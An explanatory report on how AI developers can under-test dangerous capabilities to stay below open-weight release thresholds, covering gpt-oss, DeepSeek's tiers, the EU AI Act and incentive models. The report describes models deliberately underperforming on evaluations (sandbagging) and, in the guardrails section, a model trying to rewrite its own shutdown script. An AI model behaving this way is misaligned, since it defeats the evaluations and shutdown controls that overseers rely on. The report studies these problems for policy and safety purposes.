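# Weak capability testing by AI developers to stay below open-release thresholds

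## What are open-release thresholds, and how is a model tested against them?

An open-release threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a law or a company's own policy restricts a developer from publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The developer may put the weights online for anyone to download if the model is below the threshold. Otherwise, it must keep them private or first meet extra conditions, such as showing that the model's safeguards hold up against people who try to remove them. Usually, the developer itself tests whether the model has reached the threshold.

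OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 followed this pattern. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is rated High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Before publishing, OpenAI staff retrained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that on OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained copy scored one point above o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and below it on all the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The threshold was close, though, since OpenAI was by then treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded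 that gpt-oss had not reached High. OpenAI then published the weights, which cannot be recalled.

This was a serious attempt to find the worst the model could do. But OpenAI wanted to publish the model, and it wrote the policy, chose most of the tests and decided when to stop training the dangerous copy. A less careful company in the same position could have stopped training much earlier and announced the same conclusion.

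### Open weights and tamper resistance

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It need not be open source, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training code and data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists benefits of publishing weights, including independent safety research, adaptation to under-resourced languages, and the chance to run a model without sending private data to a company's servers.

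Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not withdraw. A hosting site can take down its copy, which will deter casual users but not someone who has already saved the file.

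Most of the protection around a commercial AI service is outside the model. The company filters what users type and what the model answers, watches for misuse and closes accounts. These protections run on the company's servers, so they aren't included when the weights are released. A developer can release a filter with the model, but users can switch it off. To account for this, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without server-side protections for every model it plans to release openly, as 刘 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

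The only safeguards that go with a model's released weights are those trained into them, chiefly the tendency to refuse harmful requests. That tendency is easy to remove. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying, and its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while its general ability held steady. Resistance to trick prompts doesn't protect a model from this kind of retraining. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against such prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users who host the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

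Tamper resistance, also called durability, is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive when someone retrains or edits the weights. The most promising way to increase it is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Results vary, though, and OpenAI's filtering had little visible effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering sufficiently laborious.

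It makes sense to require proof of tamper resistance only above a certain level of capability. If a model cannot help with a biological attack even after someone has removed every safeguard, the safeguards were not preventing one. Requiring the proof for every model would burden the developers of harmless ones, including small teams and universities, with a standard that the best-funded laboratories struggle to meet. The weakness of a conditional rule is that whether it applies depends entirely on the capability test. Because tamper resistance is so hard to demonstrate, a result above the threshold may in practice rule out open release, while a result below it removes the requirement altogether.

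A wrong test result can matter a great deal. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Five months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to one of its own models because that model had the same ability.

### The steps of a capability test

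Tests of this kind took their present shape around 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, set out a workflow in which test results feed a risk assessment, which informs the decision to deploy. They wanted outside researchers and auditors involved, but held that nothing could substitute for the developer's own testing, because insiders know the model's design and have deeper access to it. That is still the main argument for letting developers test their own models.

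The tester first specifies who might do what harm with the model's help. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one as good from scratch. Assuming an attacker with less money or skill would have justified a much lighter test.

Testers check whether a model could help someone make a weapon by giving it proxy tasks, which exercise the same skills without the harm. For biology, OpenAI used four sets of questions on topics such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, working out why experiments failed, and practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. For hacking, it used five small simulated networks and competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

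Testers then choose which version of the model to test, and that choice alone can decide the result. On one of the biology sets, OpenAI's released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. Testers who want to measure ability therefore use a helpful-only version, a copy trained not to refuse. They may also use worst-case fine-tuning (OpenAI calls it malicious fine-tuning), which trains the model further to raise the dangerous skill itself, as an attacker might. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar recent test of the company's Inkling models, using copies trained to comply with harmful requests.

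Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. OpenAI trained its copy of gpt-oss to search the web while answering, gave it specialist biology data, and used o3 to plant errors in real protocols for the copy to practise finding. It also tried having many runs of the model vote on each answer, but this did not help. Developers have to judge how much elicitation is enough, and they do not always defend their judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because its policy listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools but did not show that they would match a real attacker's efforts.

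The test score is the percentage of tasks solved, with some statistical error, but the threshold is a sentence about novices and biological threats. No calculation can convert the score into a verdict on the threshold, so OpenAI compared the new model with an existing one, called a reference model. It reasoned that o3 is below High and that the retrained gpt-oss is no better than o3 overall, so gpt-oss is also below High. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the earlier judgement of o3 being correct.

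OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models to see how much danger its release would add, and found another model at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI did not retrain the other models for this comparison, and acknowledged that it was underestimating their worst-case capabilities. Bengio and colleagues raise a different concern about such comparisons, which is that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together add a large amount.

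After the tests, OpenAI weighed the scores alongside the threat analysis and the available safeguards to reach a decision. Outsiders had a limited role. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method for testing whether retraining could bring gpt-oss to High, but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. This was less than outside replication, in which people the developer does not control repeat the tests or run new ones on the same model.

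### Why a score is a lower bound

Breaking into a test system shows that a model can break into that system. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or given up too soon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell when a tester has found everything a model can do.

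In one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project left the model's weights unchanged but gave it better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the buffer overflows at the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

A little notation makes the consequence for thresholds plain. Let S be the measured score, T the threshold expressed as a score on the same test, and C the best score that a determined attacker could get out of the same weights. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, S cannot exceed C. So if S is at or above T, then C is too, and the model is over the line. But if S is below T, it follows that C is below T only when

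C − S < T − S.

The left side is the elicitation gap, the difference between the measured score and the score that a stated, stronger effort (here the attacker's) would reach. The right side is the room left under the threshold. A safety margin requires this room to be at least a certain size, to allow for error and later improvement. If a policy had set its threshold at 50% on the buffer-overflow benchmark, the first test of GPT-4 Turbo would have left 45 points of room, but the elicitation gap was at least 66 points, so the attacker's score would have been over the threshold.

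The bound applies to the test tasks, not to the real threat. A model can do well on puzzles and still be of little use against a defended company network, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues treat poor results on their hacking tasks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks. This is in tension with Barnett and Thiergart's view, but the two are easier to reconcile if the strength of the evidence depends on the testers' effort. Failure is substantial evidence of inability after months of expert work, but very weak evidence after an afternoon of prompting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, makes the related point that a claim about a model describes only a testing configuration unless it explains how the model's capabilities were elicited.

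Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the worry is human misuse, a tester only needs to find more of what a model can do than attackers could, not everything it could ever do. This is at least conceivable with a closed model, because the developer can retrain it and use versions that never refuse, while attackers cannot. Publishing the weights removes that advantage. Attackers can then do whatever the tester did, and can keep trying for years with methods that did not exist at the time of the test.

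### Four reasons for a low score

A low score may be correct because the model is weak. In that case, stronger testing would not change the result much, and the developer is right to publish.

The test may also have been careless. Perhaps the team had only a week, lacked a biologist, or never thought to give the model a web browser. This is common even without a bad motive. *Frontier Lag* finds that papers on AI capabilities typically leave out how hard the researchers tried to get the best performance from the model, and most of these researchers have no release that depends on the result.

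A developer may also keep the test weak on purpose, because a higher score would bring conditions it does not want. It could test the version that refuses, skip the retraining, or allow one attempt where an attacker would make a hundred. Under-elicitation is testing that produces a score below what a realistic attacker could reach, whether through choice, neglect or lack of means. The following sections cover deliberate under-elicitation.

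Finally, the model itself may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. The term is best reserved for the model's behaviour, not the developer's. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it had without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists hiding a dangerous capability to avoid deployment restrictions as one of two main forms of sandbagging. Sandbagging can make a test score too low even when the developer's testing is honest and well funded.

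A stronger test by someone else can often distinguish a weak model from the other three cases, because in those cases the score goes up. It is much less useful for telling neglect from intent. Suppose that two companies each give their model ten attempts at every task and report the same score, just under the threshold. One stopped at ten because its computing budget ran out, while the other had also tried a hundred, seen the score cross the threshold, and left that run out of the report. Their published documents could be identical. In less clear cases, nobody orders a weak test, but the team stops looking for improvements once the score is comfortably below the threshold, and might not be able to say afterwards why it stopped. An outsider with the weights can measure the elicitation gap, but the evidence of what caused it is in budgets, internal messages and unreported runs, all held by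 the developer.

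## Which release rules let a developer's own tests decide?

DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta each have a policy under which the company's own capability tests help decide whether it may publish a model's weights. The companies can rewrite these policies, and 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether developers will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI have proposed stricter rules, which no developer has to follow. The EU AI Act is legally binding, but it imposes duties for the most powerful models and does not forbid anyone to publish them.

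### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its Systemic Risk Management Policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

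DeepSeek compares its model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the frontier models that leading companies offer only through services they control. The result determines how much more DeepSeek has to do before release. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers. A "red line" here is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept.

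| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analyse the risk against the red lines, apply strict mitigations (preferably ones that still work after release), test without guardrails, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
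| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Show in a red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally, and get the committee's approval |

DeepSeek sets a model's tier separately in each risk area and ignores its overall ranking. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model can trail the frontier on average and still lead in one dangerous skill. Reaching the frontier in any one area triggers the L3 conditions. DeepSeek also approves open weights separately from its website and API, so a model cleared for the website is not automatically cleared for download.

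Most of the people who check the result work for DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Some of these teams have an obvious interest in releasing a model. To limit that conflict, DeepSeek keeps its evaluation teams organisationally independent of its release teams, according to ChinaTechNews. This should help, although both still work for the same company.

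If a DeepSeek model tests just below the strongest open-weight model in all four areas, the company can skip the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. A model that scores low enough to fall in L2 instead of L3 still needs both, but its release doesn't depend on a recorded safety margin.

DeepSeek promises that each model card, the document it publishes alongside a model, will list the risk areas the company tested, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. But as ChinaTechNews notes, the company relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Readers could therefore learn that DeepSeek found a safety margin but be unable to check its size.

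### How a comparison can go wrong

A comparative threshold depends on two measurements, and either can be wrong. Let C again be the best score that an attacker could get out of the new model, and R the same for the reference model. If the elicitation gaps for the two models are g(new) and g(ref), the testers will measure C − g(new) and R − g(ref). The new model will then score below the reference model whenever

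C − R < g(new) − g(ref).

Suppose an attacker could score 60% with the new model and 50% with the strongest open-weight model, so the new model belongs in L2. If weak testing yields a score of only 45% for the new model, while careful testing yields 48% for the open-weight model, the new model goes into L1 instead.

The formula also shows an advantage of comparing two models over using a fixed threshold. If testing understates both models' best scores by the same amount, the errors cancel and the ranking is correct.

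An honest developer will probably err on the cautious side, because its tests make its new model look stronger relative to a rival's than it is. Its staff know their own model best and have prompts and tools that suit it. They can also retrain it, whereas they can usually reach a rival's closed model only through a service that filters requests. A developer that wanted a low tier would have to put more effort into the reference model than into its own. An outsider could spot this if the developer published the prompts, tools and number of attempts it gave each model.

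The threshold also rises when any company publishes a stronger open-weight model. That model becomes the new reference, and a later model slightly below it falls into L1. DeepSeek could raise the threshold for its own later models by publishing an L2 model. There is a case for letting the threshold move, because withholding a model does little good when people can already download a better one. To guard against a build-up of small risks, DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but the tier still depends on the latest comparison.

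### What testing without guardrails leaves out

DeepSeek's policy requires every open-release candidate to be tested without server-side filters, which can change the results a great deal. In November 2026 Concordia AI published a DeepSeek-commissioned evaluation of the company's V4-Pro model. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. Testing only the guarded version would have given a misleading picture of the model people download.

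Worst-case fine-tuning goes further, because the tester changes the model itself. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention such a requirement, though the policy may contain one. 程 and 赵 both describe the guardrail-free test as switching off outside protections. If DeepSeek requires nothing more, its evaluators could record the model's trained refusals as failures, which is how the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test.

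A developer could then lower its model's tier by training it to refuse more often, even though anyone who downloaded the weights could train those refusals away. Testing the reference model the same way would solve this only if both models refused equally often. Testing a helpful-only version would avoid the refusals, but it would still miss any dangerous skill that an attacker could add by training the model further on specialist data.

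The L2 conditions give some weight to tamper resistance, because DeepSeek is to favour mitigations that keep working after release. But none of the accounts describes a test in which DeepSeek must retrain the model and show that the safeguards survive.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI proposal

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3. The framework applies only to open-weight models near the frontier in a risky area, and it recommends sorting them into three zones.

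In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights in full. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for versions others might make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. A model could meet this standard because it is too weak to do serious harm even after an attacker has retrained it, or because its safeguards hold up against retraining. The first is much more realistic at present because attackers can easily retrain safeguards away.

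The yellow zone covers risks that are tolerable only with further measures. The developer can let vetted researchers use the model, restrict who may download it, or offer it through its own servers while it evaluates an open release. In the red zone, where a model has crossed one of the framework's red lines, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If the developer discovers this only after publishing the model, other people are left to limit the harm.

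According to the framework, thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a published model has no server-side protections and every kind of attacker gets access at once. Unskilled attackers do not have to retrain the model themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from its weights.

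The authors don't say how much lower the thresholds should be. They ask for an overall judgement based on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society could cope. This is a sensible description of risk, since a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, has more protection against a model that helps with biology. But it gives the developer a lot of discretion, because the same test result can be above or below the threshold depending on how the developer judges society's defences.

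The developer also has to estimate how durable its safeguards are, which is hard. Tse and colleagues warn that existing methods can make a safeguard look more durable to reviewers than it is, and that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models than for closed ones. They want developers to report that uncertainty. A developer that took these warnings seriously would need a wider safety margin before placing a model in the green zone.

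The amount of outside checking depends on the model's strength. The framework recommends a third-party audit and the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and only simplified tests for those well below it. This saves effort on weak models, but it is partly circular, since the developer needs a good test to know how much testing is required. If a weak first test wrongly places a model well below the frontier, the model may never get the stronger test that would have corrected the mistake. To prevent this, the developer would have to do worst-case fine-tuning before classifying the model.

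The framework gives Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 as its example of good practice. The company first gave access to vetted security partners, then opened the model more widely through its servers, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. The framework does not specify which zone GLM-5.3 was in. This omission matters because the model can build cyber exploits. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but attackers can still get the full weights once they are published.

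### OpenAI's High level and Meta's policy

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its tiers by describing dangerous abilities in words, not by comparison with the latest rival model. In the April 2025 version, which governed the gpt-oss release, the baseline for High in biology is the set of tools available to novices in 2021. Because the date is fixed, a new open-weight model from another company does not raise the bar, as it would under DeepSeek's policy. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit software flaws of practical use to an attacker.

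OpenAI's framework allows open release of a model rated High only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deployment. Server-side safeguards don't protect published weights, so a High rating in practice blocks open release unless OpenAI can show that the safeguards inside the model are strong enough. OpenAI doesn't have to show this if the model tests below High.

OpenAI's staff run the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI doesn't need any outside body's agreement. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly and judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Other companies' releases can therefore affect the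 safeguards OpenAI requires, but not its definition of High.

Meta published comparable rules in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Under that policy, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk, and would stop development if the model would uniquely enable such an attack. Meta tested the model and made the decision itself, and it could release the model if the result was lower. Meta has since issued an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tse and colleagues cite the second version as evidence that developers themselves acknowledge that monitoring of open-weight models after release is underdeveloped. If a developer cannot see how people use a published model, it is unlikely to learn from experience that its test result was too low.

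### Two ways to lighter duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable ones. The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer calculates this figure and must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

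Article 52(2) allows the developer to contest the classification by arguing, along with its notification, that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally does not pose systemic risks. Training compute is a matter of record, but the developer can use its own capability tests to argue about risk, and a low score would support its case.

If the argument succeeds, the developer avoids the duties to evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open-weight developer may also avoid some of the Act's documentation requirements, because models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from them unless they have systemic risk. If the argument fails, the developer can still publish the weights, as long as it meets the systemic-risk duties.

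Unlike the company policies, the Act leaves it to the Commission to decide whether the developer's argument is good enough. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. But officials can learn little from low scores unless they know how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's capabilities, or test the model themselves.

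The other way for developers to get lighter duties is through the Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Appendix 2 of the Code's safety chapter lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. This mainly spares the signatory from bringing in independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

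To use this provision, the signatory needs a reference model whose risks are acceptable, and must know enough about that model's abilities and safeguards to compare the two. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also have no reason to think that the new model could cause harm in new ways, or that a change in its design or safeguards has made it more dangerous. A signatory with incomplete knowledge of the reference model must allow a wider safety margin.

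The benchmark condition makes sense for a small update to a model that has already been fully assessed, because repeating every test would cost a lot and probably find little. But the signatory runs the benchmarks, and a low result removes the outside evaluators who might have found a higher one. The formula for DeepSeek's tiers applies here too, since weaker elicitation of the new model can hide a real increase in ability.

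The remaining conditions limit how far a developer could exploit this. It would have to ignore known reasons for concern as well as run a poor test, and it has to justify its conclusion to the Commission's AI Office. A closed model would also be an unconvincing reference for an open one, because losing server-side safeguards is the kind of change that can make a model more dangerous.

### Tamper resistance and the law

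No binding law appears to require proven tamper resistance for open release. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but sets no standard that safeguards must meet after someone has retrained the model. The Code of Practice comes closer, because its signatories commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. However, the Code does not specify how much retraining the safeguards must withstand, and the commitment covers only models with systemic risk.

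California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own framework can also be breaking the law. But the developer still writes the framework, including its thresholds and the tests for them. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to explain how their testing dealt with later modifications to a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

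In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has recommended stronger safety measures for open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee calls for shared rules between developers and open-source communities, warnings to people who download models, and clear lists of prohibited uses. Warnings and licence terms can influence users who mean to obey them, but they don't make a model's safeguards harder to remove.

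## Why would a developer prefer a weak test?

A developer that tests its own model has a financial incentive not to test it too thoroughly. A simple payoff calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that incentive can be.

Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that a strong test would put its new model over the threshold. Crossing would cost it $40 million in tamper-resistance work, delay or lost release. The strong test costs $2 million more than a weak one, and the weak test is so undemanding that the model is sure to pass. The expected private cost of choosing the strong test is then

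0.3 × $40 million + $2 million = $14 million.

The developer gets nothing back for this $14 million, because passing either test leads to the same release. Unless the weak test carries a penalty or some other disadvantage, the developer is better off not testing thoroughly.

Testing accounts for only $2 million of the total. If a government paid for the strong test, the developer would still expect to lose $12 million by running it. Cheaper testing would help a developer that under-elicits because it can't afford a stronger test, but it would barely reduce the incentive to under-elicit on purpose.

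The incentive to choose a weak test is strongest when a model is likely to cross the threshold, which is also when a strong test is most needed. With a 5% chance of crossing, the strong test costs the developer $4 million on average, but with a 60% chance it costs $26 million. A developer that is confident its model is safe can therefore afford to test it thoroughly. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss the way an attacker might, which could reflect caution, confidence that the model would pass, or both.

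A developer that skips the strong test can truthfully say that it has seen no evidence of danger, without having to hide anything it knows. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, points out that capabilities emerge during training, so developers do not know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it bears itself. If publishing a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm on average, and the release conditions would prevent it, the strong test would avert $300 million of expected harm to society for $14 million. But a developer that bears 1% of the harm would save itself only $3 million. The test would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least about 4.7% of the harm.

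Withholding a model also harms society, since some people would have used it to defend themselves. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Choosing well among them requires a good estimate of what the model can do.

### What AI researchers have said about the motive

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the problem, says that developers and AI systems themselves may have incentives to make evaluations understate a model's abilities, and it calls both cases "sandbagging". It also shows that leading models of the time could follow an instruction to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones, so a developer who wanted to understate a model's dangerous abilities could have used such an instruction.

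The literature review *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) applies the argument to test design. As governments increasingly ask companies to show that their systems have passed safety evaluations, companies may prefer to develop the evaluations themselves and make them too easy. Outside testers may also be motivated to make their tests too easy if companies would rather work with whoever offers the easier test.

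Pressure inside a company can weaken a test without anyone planning to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so it can launch on time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) similarly argues that developers set up evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. It attributes this to organisational incentives, not incompetent staff. A manager who gives testers one week when they asked for six may sincerely believe that one is enough.

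Competition can make a weak test more attractive. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn that while testing is voluntary, a race between laboratories could discourage them from adopting strong tests. In the payoff model, a rival that is about to release a similar product makes delay more expensive. If this raises the cost of crossing the threshold from $40 million to $60 million, the expected cost of the strong test rises from $14 million to $20 million.

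These incentives give developers a motive to test weakly, but they do not show that a particular developer has done so. Firms that test themselves in other industries, including car making and banking, have the same motive.

### Staying ignorant on purpose

Economists have studied a closely related problem in which a duty to disclose test results can discourage firms from testing at all. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all their findings.

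*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes a firm that does not know how risky its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm will announce good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are wary of a silent firm, but less wary than if they knew its results were bad, because it may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm cannot hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it. Silence then means only that the firm has not tested, and buyers assume the product is of average risk.

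As a made-up example, suppose a product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The firm earns $10 million if buyers know the risk is low, $2 million if they know it is high, and $5 million if they know nobody has tested. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm earns $6 million on average if it tests, $1 million more than if it doesn't.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and a silent firm earns $4 million, because buyers suspect it may be hiding something. A firm that tests earns $10 million after a good result and $4 million after a bad one, or $7 million on average, so testing is now worth $3 million. If the test costs $2 million, the firm will run it only when it can keep a bad result to itself.

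Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything the firm knows, but the firm may know less than it would under voluntary disclosure.

A release threshold gives a developer even less reason to test than mandatory disclosure does. In a product market with mandatory disclosure, a good result raises sales above those of an untested product, so testing has some value before its cost is counted. Under a release threshold, a developer gets the same permission to publish whether its model passes a strong test or a weak one. In the payoff model, the information from the strong test is worth minus $12 million to the developer, before the cost of the test.

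The theory does not depend on testing being expensive. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; published as a journal article in 1985) presents an early version. A 2006 draft by Polinsky and Shavell explains that testing is free in that model, and that firms test and disclose everything even when the law does not require it, because a firm that could have tested for free looks bad if it stays silent. A duty to disclose can remove this pressure by providing an innocent explanation for silence.

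Mandatory disclosure is not necessarily a mistake. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), sellers who are free to keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, and a duty to disclose corrects this. But that result assumes that sellers receive the full social value of what they learn. An AI developer does not, because much of the benefit of discovering a dangerous capability goes to strangers whom the capability might otherwise have harmed.

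Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) also find, in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers are probably in this position. They know what data they used and have seen the model's scores during training, so they may have a fair idea of what a strong test would show.

### Designing a test to persuade

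A developer can also choose a test that falls between thorough and useless. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how someone can design an honest test to favor the decision they want, even when the judge knows the test was designed that way.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if the chance reaches 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates three in seven innocent ones. When it incriminates a defendant, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

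The same method works for a model release. Suppose a regulator believes that 30% of models like this one are dangerous, and will allow release if the chance of danger is 10% or less. With no test, it refuses. The developer wants a test that passes as many models as possible while keeping the chance of danger among the passing ones down to 10%. Such a test should pass every safe model and a fraction x of the dangerous ones, where

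0.3x ÷ (0.7 + 0.3x) = 0.1.

This gives x = 7/27, so the test passes about 26% of dangerous models. Of 1,000 models, 700 are safe and 300 are dangerous. The test passes all 700 safe models and about 78 dangerous ones. The regulator knows that a tenth of the 778 models that pass are dangerous, but lets the developer publish because that meets its standard.

A perfect test would pass only 700. In the payoff model, using this weaker test instead reduces the developer's expected cost of crossing the threshold from $12 million to about $8.9 million.

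A stricter standard would force the developer to design a better test. If the regulator accepted only a 5% chance of danger, the developer could let through about 12% of dangerous models instead of 26%. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* about sellers who don't know the quality of what they sell. When such sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and raising the standard for certification can make the market better informed. A developer that announces only that its model is "below the threshold" is issuing a pass/fail certificate.

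### When nobody can see the effort

The regulator in this example does fairly well because it knows how the test works and the developer reports the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to medical trials, where researchers must register the design before enrolling patients. A capability test is harder to specify fully in advance. The developer can describe the questions accurately and still leave out how little it did to help the model answer them.

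A formula from Bova and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They treat testing as a search for the highest level of danger that a model can reach. If R is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level, the chance of missing that the model is over the threshold is

exp(−R).

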